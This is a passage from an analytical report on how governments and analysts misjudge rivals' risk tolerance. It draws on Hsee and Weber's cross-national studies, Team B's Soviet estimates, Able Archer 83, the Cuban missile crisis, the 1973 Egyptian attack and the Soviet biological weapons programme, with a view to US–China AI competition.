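Plous's surveys measured what each side wanted but not how much risk it would accept. For *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) asked 99 students at the University of Chicago and 110 students at a university in Shanghai to choose between sure sums and coin flips. Some questions involved lottery winnings and others a traffic fine. The students also predicted what a typical college student in each country would choose. Hsee and Weber treated one yuan as worth one dollar because students in both cities spent about 300 a month in their own currency.

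They scored the answers on the same 1-to-8 scale as their 1997 prediction study, on which higher scores are bolder. These are the averages across the four sets of questions:

| Students being judged | Their own choices | American predictions | Chinese predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 3.41 | 4.19 | 5.03 |
| Chinese | 4.23 | 3.65 | 4.28 |

Both groups wrongly judged the Americans to be bolder than the Chinese. The Americans underestimated the boldness of the Chinese by about 0.6 points and thought other Americans bolder than they were. The Chinese overestimated the boldness of the Americans by about 1.6 points but were almost exactly right about their compatriots.

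If people generally assumed that foreigners were reckless, the American students should also have overestimated how much risk the Chinese would take. Hsee and Weber's 1997 proposal that predictions drift towards risk neutrality doesn't fit well either. Such a drift could raise a cautious observer's prediction to the neutral point of 4.5 but not past it, and the Chinese students predicted 5.03 for Americans.

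Hsee and Weber attributed the misjudgment to a shared stereotype that Americans are adventurous and Chinese are careful. They reasoned that people can think of a friend or classmate when they predict their compatriots' choices, but have only the stereotype to go on for a distant country. Earlier research had also suggested that Americans were bolder. A 1978 study, for example, found that Americans were more likely than Taiwanese to advise others to choose an insecure job with bright prospects over a safe one. Hsee and Weber had expected the same pattern.

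The reported test statistic implies a large gap between the two groups' own choices, about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese student would be bolder than a randomly chosen American about 72% of the time. The evidence on predictions is less consistent. For losses, the Chinese students still clearly overestimated the Americans' boldness, but the Americans underestimated the Chinese students' boldness by only about 0.4 points, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

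Hsee and Weber also excluded inconsistent sets of answers, such as those of a student who preferred a small sure gain to the coin flip but preferred the coin flip to a larger sure gain. The main statistical test of the predictions seems to have included only about 93 of the 209 students. Those who answered every set consistently may not have been typical.

### Bolder, or less worried?

A second study in the same article found that the difference between the two nationalities depended on the type of choice. Hsee and Weber gave 66 students at Ohio State University and 65 at Shanghai Jiaotong University three kinds of decision. They could put their savings in a fixed-return account or in a stock that would return either 0% or 8%. They could write a term paper on a safe topic or on a provocative one that would score either 60 or 100. They could take a headache drug with a certain effect or one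 that would either do nothing or shorten the headache by eight days.

The Chinese students were bolder about investments, scoring 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 4 compared with 2.26 for the Americans, a gap of about half a standard deviation. On essays, the Chinese students scored 2.42 and the Americans 2.34, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups scored 2.36 on medicine. Because this study did not collect predictions, it does not show whether the stereotype misleads people about anything other than money.

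Hsee and Weber explained the pattern with the cushion hypothesis. Chinese students could turn to more relatives for financial help, so a bad investment would hurt them less, but relatives can't rescue someone from a bad grade or a useless drug. On average, the Chinese students named 6.5 relatives they could ask for money, compared with 3.4 for the Americans. The two groups named almost the same number they could ask for emotional support. When they controlled for financial support, Hsee and Weber found that nationality no longer had a statistically significant effect on investment choices.

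If the cushion hypothesis is right, the Chinese students were bolder because they had less to lose. They may have had no greater taste for gambling at all. Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, tested this by separating perceived risk from people's attitude to it. They modelled the price a person would pay for a risky investment X as

price(X) = V(X) − bR(X),

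where V is the value of the investment, R is how risky the person thinks it is, and b is how strongly the person dislikes the risk they perceive. A high price can result from a low R or a low b, and only a low b shows a high risk tolerance.

The participants were 86 American, 85 Chinese, 81 Polish and 31 German students. They priced 12 hypothetical investments and rated the risk of each from 0 to 100. Every national group offered less, on average, than the investments' average expected value of $682. Chinese students offered an average of $487 and rated the risk at 41.9, while American students offered $320 and rated it at 52.2. Within each country, most students offered less for investments they saw as riskier, including 76% of the Americans and 67% of the Chinese. The mix of attitudes toward perceived risk did not differ significantly between countries.

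Weber and Hsee concluded that perceived risk accounted for almost all of the national difference in prices, which may be slightly too strong. They estimated that perceived risk lowered the price more than twice as much for Americans as for Chinese, although the difference among the four countries was only marginally significant. The study is therefore good evidence that perceived risk mattered, but it does not rule out a smaller difference in risk tolerance.

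They compare their finding with earlier research on entrepreneurs, whom people often imagine as natural gamblers. In that research, an overly optimistic view of the risks set entrepreneurs apart from other managers.

Hsee and Weber also considered another explanation for the Chinese results, an "opportunity hypothesis", according to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Hsee compared China at the time to America during the Gold Rush, with a fast-growing economy that rewarded people for taking great risks. If this explanation is right, the stereotype that Chinese people are careful may once have been accurate and then become outdated.

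The Polish students provide a partial test, because Poland was also moving from a planned economy to a market. If the opportunity hypothesis were right, they should have behaved much like the Chinese, but they offered $352, much closer to the American figure. Another study by Weber, Hsee and a colleague found that Chinese proverbs gave more risk-seeking advice than American ones, which also suggests that the difference predates the market reforms. But evidence from four countries and some proverbs isn't enough to settle the question, and growth may have changed attitudes in China since the 1990s.

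### From students to governments

Neither explanation implies that a Chinese government would take greater risks with weapons or AI. Relatives can help after a failed investment but not after a nuclear war, and the Chinese students were no bolder than the Americans when choosing a headache drug. Hsee still thought such research could be useful in foreign policy. He told Chicago Booth that a recent crisis with the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein had partly been a matter of predicting how much risk Saddam would take. But a national average is a poor guide to one leader. Even with the large gap in the 1999 study, if one American and one Chinese student were picked at random, the American would be bolder more than a quarter of the time.

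Using students as subjects may matter less than it seems, at least in studies of how people perceive financial risk. Weber and Hsee cite a 1997 study of students and professional security analysts in the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Cultural background was a better predictor than occupation of how risky people found a gamble, and Taiwanese analysts did not differ significantly from Taiwanese students. However, the analysts were judging gambles and had no cabinet, army or rival to consider.

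A survey comparing American and Chinese views on AI could combine the two designs. Officials or AI developers in each country would rank the four combinations of racing and holding back. Measuring risk tolerance would also require them to say how likely they think a serious accident is, what they would lose by waiting, and how high the chance of an accident would have to be before they delayed a system. Each group would then predict all of the other's answers. If American respondents correctly predicted how likely Chinese respondents thought an accident was but overestimated the chance of one that Chinese respondents would accept, the Americans would have overrated Chinese risk tolerance. If they got only the accident estimate wrong, they would have misjudged Chinese beliefs about the risk.

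## Did Washington and Moscow misread each other's willingness to risk nuclear war?

Plous had to use stand-ins for Soviet leaders. Historians can partly fill this gap with American agencies' records of what they expected from those leaders, and with what Soviet officers said about the same years after the Cold War. The most disputed American judgement came from Team B, an outside panel, in 1976.

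### Team B's case against the CIA

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board is a panel of outsiders. In the mid-1970s several of its members thought that the National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' agreed written judgements, understated the Soviet threat. They asked for a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three outside teams then examined the agencies' secret data. Two studied air defence and missile accuracy, and the name Team B stuck to the third, which studied Soviet objectives.

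Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired Team B. The other members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, and two officials who later served under Ronald Reagan, Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) points out that the organisers deliberately chose people who took a dark view of the Soviet threat.

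Team B's main argument was that the CIA was mirror imaging by assuming Soviet leaders shared the American idea that nuclear weapons serve only to deter, since neither side could survive a war. Soviet military writings discussed how to win such a war. The Soviet Union was also spending heavily on civil defence and building large, accurate missiles suited to attacking missile silos and unnecessary for destroying cities. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also warned that within ten years they might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly with military force.

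Pipes set out the argument for the public in a 1977 *Commentary* essay, *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*. He wrote that Soviet doctrine called for striking first if war seemed imminent and for having more weapons than the enemy. He also thought Soviet leaders would bear losses that Americans could not imagine accepting, because their country had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

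Pipes was writing about perceived risk and stakes, to use the terms from this report's first section. The Soviet leaders he described thought they had a fair chance of winning and minded the losses less, but they did not enjoy gambling. His argument therefore depends on how many people they expected to lose.

CIA studies from the end of the decade, summarised by Garthoff, estimated about 85 million immediate Soviet deaths with little or no preparation. Full use of urban shelters would reduce the figure to 60 million, and evacuating the cities as well would reduce it to 15 million. Only the last figure is below Soviet losses in the Second World War, and emptying every Soviet city would have given the United States ample warning. The CIA concluded that civil defence would not embolden Soviet leaders to accept a high risk of nuclear war. The military intelligence services disagreed and thought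 it would strengthen Soviet resolve in a crisis.

### What follows from finding nothing

Team B worried that Soviet engineers were learning to find American submarines by means other than sound. US intelligence had no evidence of such a system, and Team B treated that lack of evidence as ominous.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% chance that a secret programme exists and thinks that intelligence would miss a real one 60% of the time. If there is no programme, intelligence will certainly find nothing. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the programme exists is

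(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 20%.

The failed search should have made the analyst less worried, though Team B could fairly say that the danger was still above zero, especially since the US Navy would not share its data with Team B or the CIA. A lack of evidence raises the estimate only if it is more likely when a programme exists than when none does, for instance because censors have withdrawn papers that physicists would normally publish. An analyst who believes censors have done this should be able to point to the papers that stopped appearing.

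The submarine threat never appeared.

### The weapons

Most of Team B's claims about hardware were wrong. These are the main ones, with the outcomes that Garthoff reports:

| Team B's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had 235 |
| The CIA was wrong to expect the SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile programme to stay small | Moscow deployed none |
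| Moscow might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| Moscow would field a mobile missile defence | It never did |
| The arms build-up was accelerating, and the economy would not restrain it | Moscow had just slowed its military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the threat. He took part in these disputes and had helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, so his broader judgements deserve some caution, but the bomber count does not depend on his opinions. He also criticises the official estimates, which exaggerated the pace of Soviet strategic modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986, so Team B was raising numbers that were already too high.

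Team B had some reason to distrust the agencies. In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that US estimates had repeatedly undercounted future Soviet missile deployments. He was right about the 1960s. In 1964, after the missile gap had proved exaggerated, the agencies predicted that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figure, expected no more than 900, but the actual number was 1,371.

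Garthoff traces this error to analysts' assumption that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would do. He finds the assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted to deter an attack and was deploying more than 1,000. The analysts had projected American deterrence theory onto Moscow, although American behaviour would have been a better basis for predicting Soviet deployments.

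But an undercount of missiles is weak evidence of how much risk their owner will accept. Even a very timid government might need a very large force to be sure of firing back, if it could launch only a small share of its missiles after an attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a former Soviet missile official, told Hines he had calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The Soviet missile forces' research institute put the share at 10%. To be sure of launching 100 missiles after such an attack, a government would need 1,000 at the institute's figure and 5,000 at Kalashnikov's.

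Soviet arms manufacturers also had their own reasons to keep building. According to Hines, the leadership under Leonid Brezhnev was so reluctant to disappoint any part of the arms industry that at one point the country had 12 intercontinental missile programmes in development. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored Hines's research, was not entirely persuaded that industry had this much influence. But if it had even half as much, the size of the arsenal was poor evidence of what Soviet leaders thought about war.

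### The doctrine

The best evidence on Soviet thinking comes from interviews that Hines began in 1990 with retired generals, military analysts, party officials and weapons designers. The Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) is based on these interviews, and Hines also used them in his thesis. He tried to interview each person separately and ask them all the same questions. He also interviewed former American officials.

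Hines relied on old men's memories, which are an imperfect source. One senior party adviser insisted that Soviet intelligence had heard of the American MX missile as early as 1963, although Hines told him that the programme began in the 1970s. The witnesses also had reputations to protect. However, Hines could not get access to useful defence archives for the years after 1963, and his witnesses admitted things that did not flatter them.

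Several of those admissions support Team B. General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the General Staff, said that the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority, "just as the U.S." did. Another analyst said that Moscow officially adopted parity only after 1985. Soviet planners never accepted mutual vulnerability as desirable, and they saw no conflict between deterring a war and preparing to fight one. Garthoff, however, says there was demonstrably evidence that the Soviets accepted parity or mutual deterrence. Hines's witnesses seem the better guide here, at least to military thinking, because Garthoff, according to Hines, relied mainly on published sources and conversations with Soviet diplomats.

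Pipes claimed in 2003 that later evidence had completely vindicated Team B on Soviet strategy. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's chapter, defended Team B more modestly. He accepted that some of its projections were wrong but thought it had forced analysts to see that Soviet leaders held different views of nuclear war. Rosen and, up to a point, Garthoff agreed that mirror imaging had distorted the estimates. Analysts had underestimated Soviet medium-range bombers and missiles because Americans cared most about weapons that could reach America. Team B repeated this mistake when it treated the Backfire, a bomber that Moscow intended for Europe and Asia, as a threat to the United States.

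Team B misjudged why the Soviets wanted superiority. Hines's Soviet interviewees described a race in which one side was always pulling ahead. By their estimate, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s. They wanted a lead because they thought anything less would soon become a deficit. Informed Soviet military leaders did not think any lead would make a meaningful victory possible.

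Richard Betts, another commentator on Garthoff's chapter, distinguished a state's political motives for having weapons from its plans for using them in a war. Team B inferred political ambition from offensive Soviet war plans, but American plans would have supported the same inference about the United States. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that US nuclear war plans consistently included an option to strike first on clear warning of a Soviet attack.

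### Striking first out of fear

The interviews also showed that American officials underestimated the risk of Soviet pre-emption, coming to think it improbable that Moscow would try to strike first if it believed an attack was imminent. In the 1960s, however, the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, and other commanders wanted the ability to pre-empt because they doubted that their forces could retaliate after a surprise attack. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin strongly opposed the idea. Pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, according to Burr and Savranskaya. Hines and his colleagues thought the American misjudgement might have been disastrous in a crisis, because a move by Washington could have provoked the strike it considered unlikely.

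A government can consider pre-emption without having any taste for gambling. Let A be its loss if it strikes first and suffers whatever retaliation follows, B its loss if the enemy strikes first, and q the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting costs qB on average, so pre-emption is better when

q > A/B.

If A = 80 and B = 100, the government has to be more than 80% sure that an attack is coming before it strikes. If it dreads the worst outcome so much that it treats a loss of 100 as twice as bad as a loss of 80, the threshold falls to 50%. In this simple case, a more risk-averse government is quicker to strike, because striking replaces a gamble with a known loss. In reality, the loss from striking first would be far from certain, which gives a cautious government a strong reason to wait. Still, American officials who thought Soviet leaders were cautious could not conclude from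 that caution alone that the Soviets would never strike first.

Confusion between pre-emption and unprovoked attack also affected how people read the archives. In the early 1990s, some analysts took East German records of Warsaw Pact exercises as proof that the alliance planned to use nuclear weapons first. Hines and his co-authors replied that in these exercises NATO always began preparing a nuclear strike and the Soviet side responded. The correction is fair, but the exercises are weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because both alliances assumed in their assessments that the other would start the war.

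### Would Soviet leaders have taken the risk?

Most of the testimony on willingness to run risks contradicts Team B. In 1972 the General Staff briefed Brezhnev, Kosygin and Grechko on a simulated American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of industry. The officers then asked Brezhnev to press a button that would launch dummy missiles in reply. Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, trembled and repeatedly asked Grechko whether this was really an exercise. He said no political leader took part in another nuclear exercise before 1990.

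The only source for the story is one man's memory, but other evidence is consistent with it. A Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In the early 1980s Cuban leader Fidel Castro urged a harder line against Washington that might include nuclear strikes. Moscow sent experts to explain what the fallout would do to Cuba.

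Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for Soviet military intelligence, thought the enormous spending on shelters and stockpiles showed that the Soviet leadership was prepared to enter a nuclear war under certain circumstances. Hines reads the shelters as a sign of pessimism, since a government that expected to disarm its enemy would have less need of them. Both readings are plausible, because shelters would be useful to a leader planning a war and to one who feared an attack.

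The ten years covered by Team B's warning ended in 1986, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power and seeking disarmament. Garthoff counts the warning as a plain failure. But Team B had warned that Soviet leaders might act more boldly once they felt superior, and according to both Garthoff and Hines they never felt secure enough for that. The lack of a confrontation therefore does not show how they would have behaved if they had felt superior. The 1972 briefing is better evidence, because it shows what the leaders had heard about the consequences of war. If Danilevich remembered it correctly, Brezhnev did not think the country could easily withstand a nuclear war, and Team B had misread how dangerous he thought such a war would be and probably also how much risk he would accept.

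### How Moscow saw Washington

Almost all of Hines's Soviet witnesses said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. They based this largely on American hardware. Satellite photographs showed that American missile silos were lightly protected by Soviet standards and stood close to one another and to their launch control centres. Soviet commanders reasoned that such missiles could not survive an attack and must therefore be meant for a first strike. They also pointed to the growing accuracy of American warheads and to the Pershing II missiles that reached Europe in 1983, which could hit Soviet command posts with very little warning. Germany's surprise attack of June 1941 influenced all their planning.

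Team B had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet missiles. Each side saw that the other had weapons useful for starting a war and concluded that it might intend to start one. Moscow was right that American plans allowed for a first strike, but the plans allowed one only on warning of a Soviet attack.

In 1981 the KGB, then under Yuri Andropov, and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, named after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad had to look for signs that Western governments were preparing a surprise strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said the signs included lights burning late in government offices and unusual blood drives. He said that his colleagues doubted the theory but sent in the alarming details that headquarters wanted. Moscow could read those reports as confirming its fears.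 Garthoff calls the alert unparalleled and says that it lasted through much of the decade, with a peak in late 1983.

That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

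American intelligence agencies were slow to believe that the Soviets really feared an attack. A Special National Intelligence Estimate concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. Reagan had been more willing to believe they were afraid. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

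In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had pressed for Team B, reviewed the episode. It criticised the 1984 estimate as overconfident and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger" in 1983. The government released the review in 2015.

Several historians think the board overstated the danger. Vojtech Mastny, in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), doubted that the exercise had brought the superpowers close to war. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used records from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that their intelligence services recognised Able Archer as a routine exercise. He also found that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, quotes one of Hines's interviewees as saying that each side had badly misread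 the other's intentions but that war was never imminent between 1970 and 1987.

The two camps disagree less about Soviet fear in general than about the week of Able Archer. RYAN and the interviews are strong evidence that many Soviet officials thought an American first strike was possible. It is much less certain that the leadership mistook Able Archer for the start of one. The aircraft alert alone does not show that it did, since commanders might have ordered the alert as a precaution during a large NATO exercise. East European files show no panic, which is evidence against a serious war scare in Moscow, but Moscow may not have shared its worst fears with its allies. Even if Soviet leaders were badly frightened, they might have decided to wait, and no one has produced a Soviet document showing that they considered striking first that November.

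## When have analysts underrated a rival's willingness to take risks?

In 1962, US intelligence assumed that Soviet leaders were cautious and judged that they were unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973, when it judged that Egypt was unlikely to attack, and Western governments were slow to recognize the extent of the Soviet biological weapons program. In all three cases the rival did something dangerous that observers had thought unlikely, but this doesn't show that the observers had misjudged its willingness to take risks. In 1976, by contrast, Team B would have made better forecasts if it had assumed that Soviet leaders were cautious.

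### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships brought large amounts of military equipment to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's government had survived an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs a year earlier. On 19 September the US agencies gave their view of the shipments in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a Special National Intelligence Estimate (one written at short notice) with the number 85-3-62. They reasoned roughly as follows:

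1. Moscow was sending weapons mainly to protect Castro against an American attempt to overthrow him.
2. It hoped to do this by strengthening Cuba's defences and threatening Soviet retaliation.
3. An offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene, which would defeat the purpose, and Soviet leaders evidently knew this.
4. Medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but would mean accepting far more risk than it had accepted so far.
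5. Moscow was therefore unlikely to send them.

The agencies also considered lighter offensive weapons, such as bombers. They wrote that Moscow's decision to send these would depend heavily on whether it thought it could bring them in without a US military reaction. They should have asked the same question about the missiles, but they relied on past Soviet conduct instead. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

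In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), published in the CIA's classified journal, Sherman Kent defended the estimate, which the office he headed had drafted, and denied that his analysts had ignored evidence. Human observers had sent in more than a thousand pieces of information over six months, but the CIA's inspector general could connect only eight with the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those eight should have made analysts stop and think, but none of these had arrived by 19 September. So the analysts considered how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises, and assumed that those leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro.

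Sherman Kent's main argument was that the error was Khrushchev's. The analysts missed the decision to put missiles in Cuba, he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". The United States reacted much as the analysts had expected, and Kent thought this validated their estimate in a way.

The agencies had to predict what Khrushchev would do, including his mistakes. Kent was right that Khrushchev misread Washington, but knowing how Americans would react was little help if Khrushchev expected them to react differently. One of Kent's own conditions for predicting a foreign leader was that the leader be well informed, yet he did not raise his suspicion that the Kremlin trusted stolen documents over its ambassador's ordinary reports until after the crisis.

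In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) mainly criticises Kent's article for showing no sign that anyone tested the assumption that Moscow understood the American mood. He describes the analysts' model of a Soviet leader as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". He also notes that the CIA's director, John McCone, had told a National Security Council group on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, though one study that Smith cites sees no general lesson in McCone's dissent. The CIA's introduction to Kent's collected essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, calls the estimate one of the greatest blunders of its kind in US intelligence. But a later head of the CIA's analysts agreed with Kent that analysis had not failed.

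Kent had a good argument against always reporting the worst case. An analyst who does so will raise false alarms until nobody listens, or will frighten the government into a bad decision. Smith would instead have analysts state the assumptions behind a forecast and flag unlikely but very damaging outcomes. Kent's objection doesn't really apply to this approach. The agencies could have called the missiles unlikely and added that their judgement would not hold if Moscow expected to finish the sites before anyone noticed.

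### What Khrushchev thought he was risking

Archives opened and testimony given since the 1980s support the agencies' view that Moscow wanted to protect Castro. American files on Operation Mongoose, the covert campaign against Cuba, included a July 1962 option to "use a provocation" and overthrow Castro by military force. After former officials saw some of these files in 1989, Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the crisis, said a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion (Cold War International History Project, 2024).

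The agencies wrongly thought that conventional weapons would be enough for Moscow. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalled in American Heritage that his father did not believe Castro could withstand the Americans. If so, Khrushchev thought he would probably lose Cuba by holding back. He said much the same to Czechoslovak leaders on 30 October, according to *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), though he had just agreed to withdraw the missiles and needed to present the affair as a success.

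Khrushchev also thought the odds were better than they were. Smith writes that he expected working missiles to deter an American attack once Washington learned of them. He therefore had to keep them secret only until they were ready. According to The American Scholar's review of *Nuclear Folly*, Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, a Soviet general warned that Cuba had no place to hide a chicken, let alone a rocket, but Khrushchev went ahead. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), which draws on newly opened Russian military files, calls the operation a poorly thought-through gamble that depended on "improbably good luck". The planning was careless in smaller ways too. The Wilson Center, which published translations of the files, notes that Soviet troops arrived with equipment that soon corroded in the tropical climate.

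The deployment example in the first section shows how much depended on secrecy. There, a risk-neutral state gambled if it put the chance of disaster below 9.1%, or below 22.7% if it would lose something by waiting. Suppose Khrushchev saw a 20% chance that the Americans would find the missiles early, and even odds that they would then attack. Suppose he also saw a 2% chance of an attack once the missiles were ready. The total risk would be

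0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%.

A risk-neutral leader would take this bet only if he otherwise expected to lose Cuba. If the chance of early discovery was 90%, the risk would be about 45%, and he should refuse even if he expected to lose Cuba. So the general's warning mattered more than Khrushchev's attitude toward risk.

Wishful thinking, rather than a bold leader's acceptance of the odds, may explain why Khrushchev dismissed the warning. Jervis suggests that leaders who are gloomy about the future may exaggerate their chance of immediate success because it lets them believe that an intolerable problem has a solution. Kent similarly guessed that the large gains on offer had wishfully "nudged" Moscow's estimate of the American mood. The poet Robert Frost came back from Moscow that September saying that Khrushchev thought Americans were too liberal to fight. Stewart Udall, who was on the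 same trip, later said he didn't believe Khrushchev had said it, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*.

Khrushchev's behaviour after the Americans discovered the missiles is better evidence, because it shows what he did once he saw the risk. On 22 and 23 October he told the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership, that they had not wanted to start a war, only "to intimidate and restrain the USA". These words come from notes in the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), which the speakers had no reason to think Americans would read. The Presidium discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against a landing in Cuba but postponed the decision. It then ordered most of the ships still on their way to turn back, but not the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was carrying nuclear warheads and was close to a Cuban port.

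The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962) records that by 25 October Khrushchev was proposing to dismantle the missiles in return for an American commitment. He sounded much bolder that week in a private talk with an American businessman. According to an American official's summary in Hilsman's *Memorandum from Hilsman to Rusk, October 26*, he said that if the United States doubted his resolve it should attack Cuba, and that the American base at Guantánamo would disappear on the first day. On 27 October he also demanded that the United States give up bases in Turkey. The next day he settled for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the American missiles would leave Turkey.

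In the Cuban case, analysts mainly misjudged how much risk Khrushchev saw and what he had at stake. They may also have underrated his willingness to take risks, since he ignored a clear warning. Only documents from before his decision could settle that, but the Presidium notes date from October, after he had made it.

The deployment was still dangerous. Kennedy estimated that the chance of nuclear war had been "between one out of three and even" (quoted in Saradzhyan 2021, a review of Plokhy's book). American leaders did not know that the Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force one of them to the surface. The submarine's captain thought war had begun and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, but a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

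### Egypt's limited war

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967. By 1973, Israeli military intelligence was working from two assumptions that Israelis later called "the concept". According to the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, these were that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and cripple the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

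The concept rested partly on secret reports from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, and it described Egyptian thinking fairly well until the autumn of 1972. That October, President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that they would fight with the weapons they had, and he dismissed the war minister, who had objected.

Sadat had given up on recapturing Sinai by force. He planned for his army to cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip a few miles deep and hold it until the superpowers stepped in. Anti-aircraft missiles near the canal could protect the strip, so Egypt did not need to destroy the Israeli air force on the ground. The concept was probably right that Egypt could not win a full war without better aircraft, but Sadat was planning a limited one.

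Suppose that defeat would cost Egypt 60 and that doing nothing would cost it 20, because Israel would keep Sinai and diplomacy would remain stuck. Reconquering all of Sinai is worth 100. The inequality in the first section gives the chance of success that would justify fighting for it:

(60 − 20) / (100 + 60) = 25%.

If Egypt's real chance of driving Israel out of Sinai is 5%, it should not attack. Suppose instead that Egypt seeks a foothold, which is worth only 40 because it merely restarts negotiations. The threshold for attacking rises to (60 − 20) / (40 + 60) = 40%, so a limited war needs better odds than a full one. But holding a narrow strip under missile cover is far easier than driving Israel out. If the chance of holding the strip is 50%, attacking is worth −10 on average and waiting is worth −20, so a risk-neutral Egypt attacks even though it expects a loss.

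Jervis argues more generally that a country is especially likely to strike when it is optimistic about fighting now, sees little hope of a good diplomatic settlement, and expects its military position to get worse. Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, later admitted in his memoirs that Americans, because of their idea of rationality, had not taken seriously the possibility that a state would start a war to restore its self-respect, without hope of winning.

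Egypt also hid its preparations inside a large exercise, and an earlier false alarm made them harder to recognise. In the spring of 1973, Israel mobilised some of its forces after warnings of war. Military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, and it became more confident in the concept when no attack came. Israeli analysts still rated the probability of war as low on 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked.

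A few hundred Egyptians died in the crossing, where Egypt's planners had expected thousands. On 14 October Sadat sent his tanks beyond the missile cover, partly to relieve pressure on Syria, and lost about 250 of them in a day. Israeli forces then crossed the canal themselves and surrounded an Egyptian army. The war was a serious gamble, and Sadat had accepted that losses would probably be heavy. But the original plan, which kept Egyptian forces within the missile cover, looks quite cautious. The Israelis had mainly misjudged the stakes, in particular how much Egypt would gain from a small success and how much it was losing by waiting. They had also misjudged the odds, because they were estimating Egypt's chances in a larger war than the one it had planned.

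### Secret biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and was one of the three states that held the official copies, but then expanded its own biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories. The programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people.

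The Soviet biological weapons program surprised Western intelligence less than the other two cases did. American agencies suspected a violation by the mid-1970s, and Washington raised the matter publicly in 1980. They mainly missed the program's scale, which became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought them of little military use, so it was easy to assume that Moscow would also see no reason to run large risks for them.

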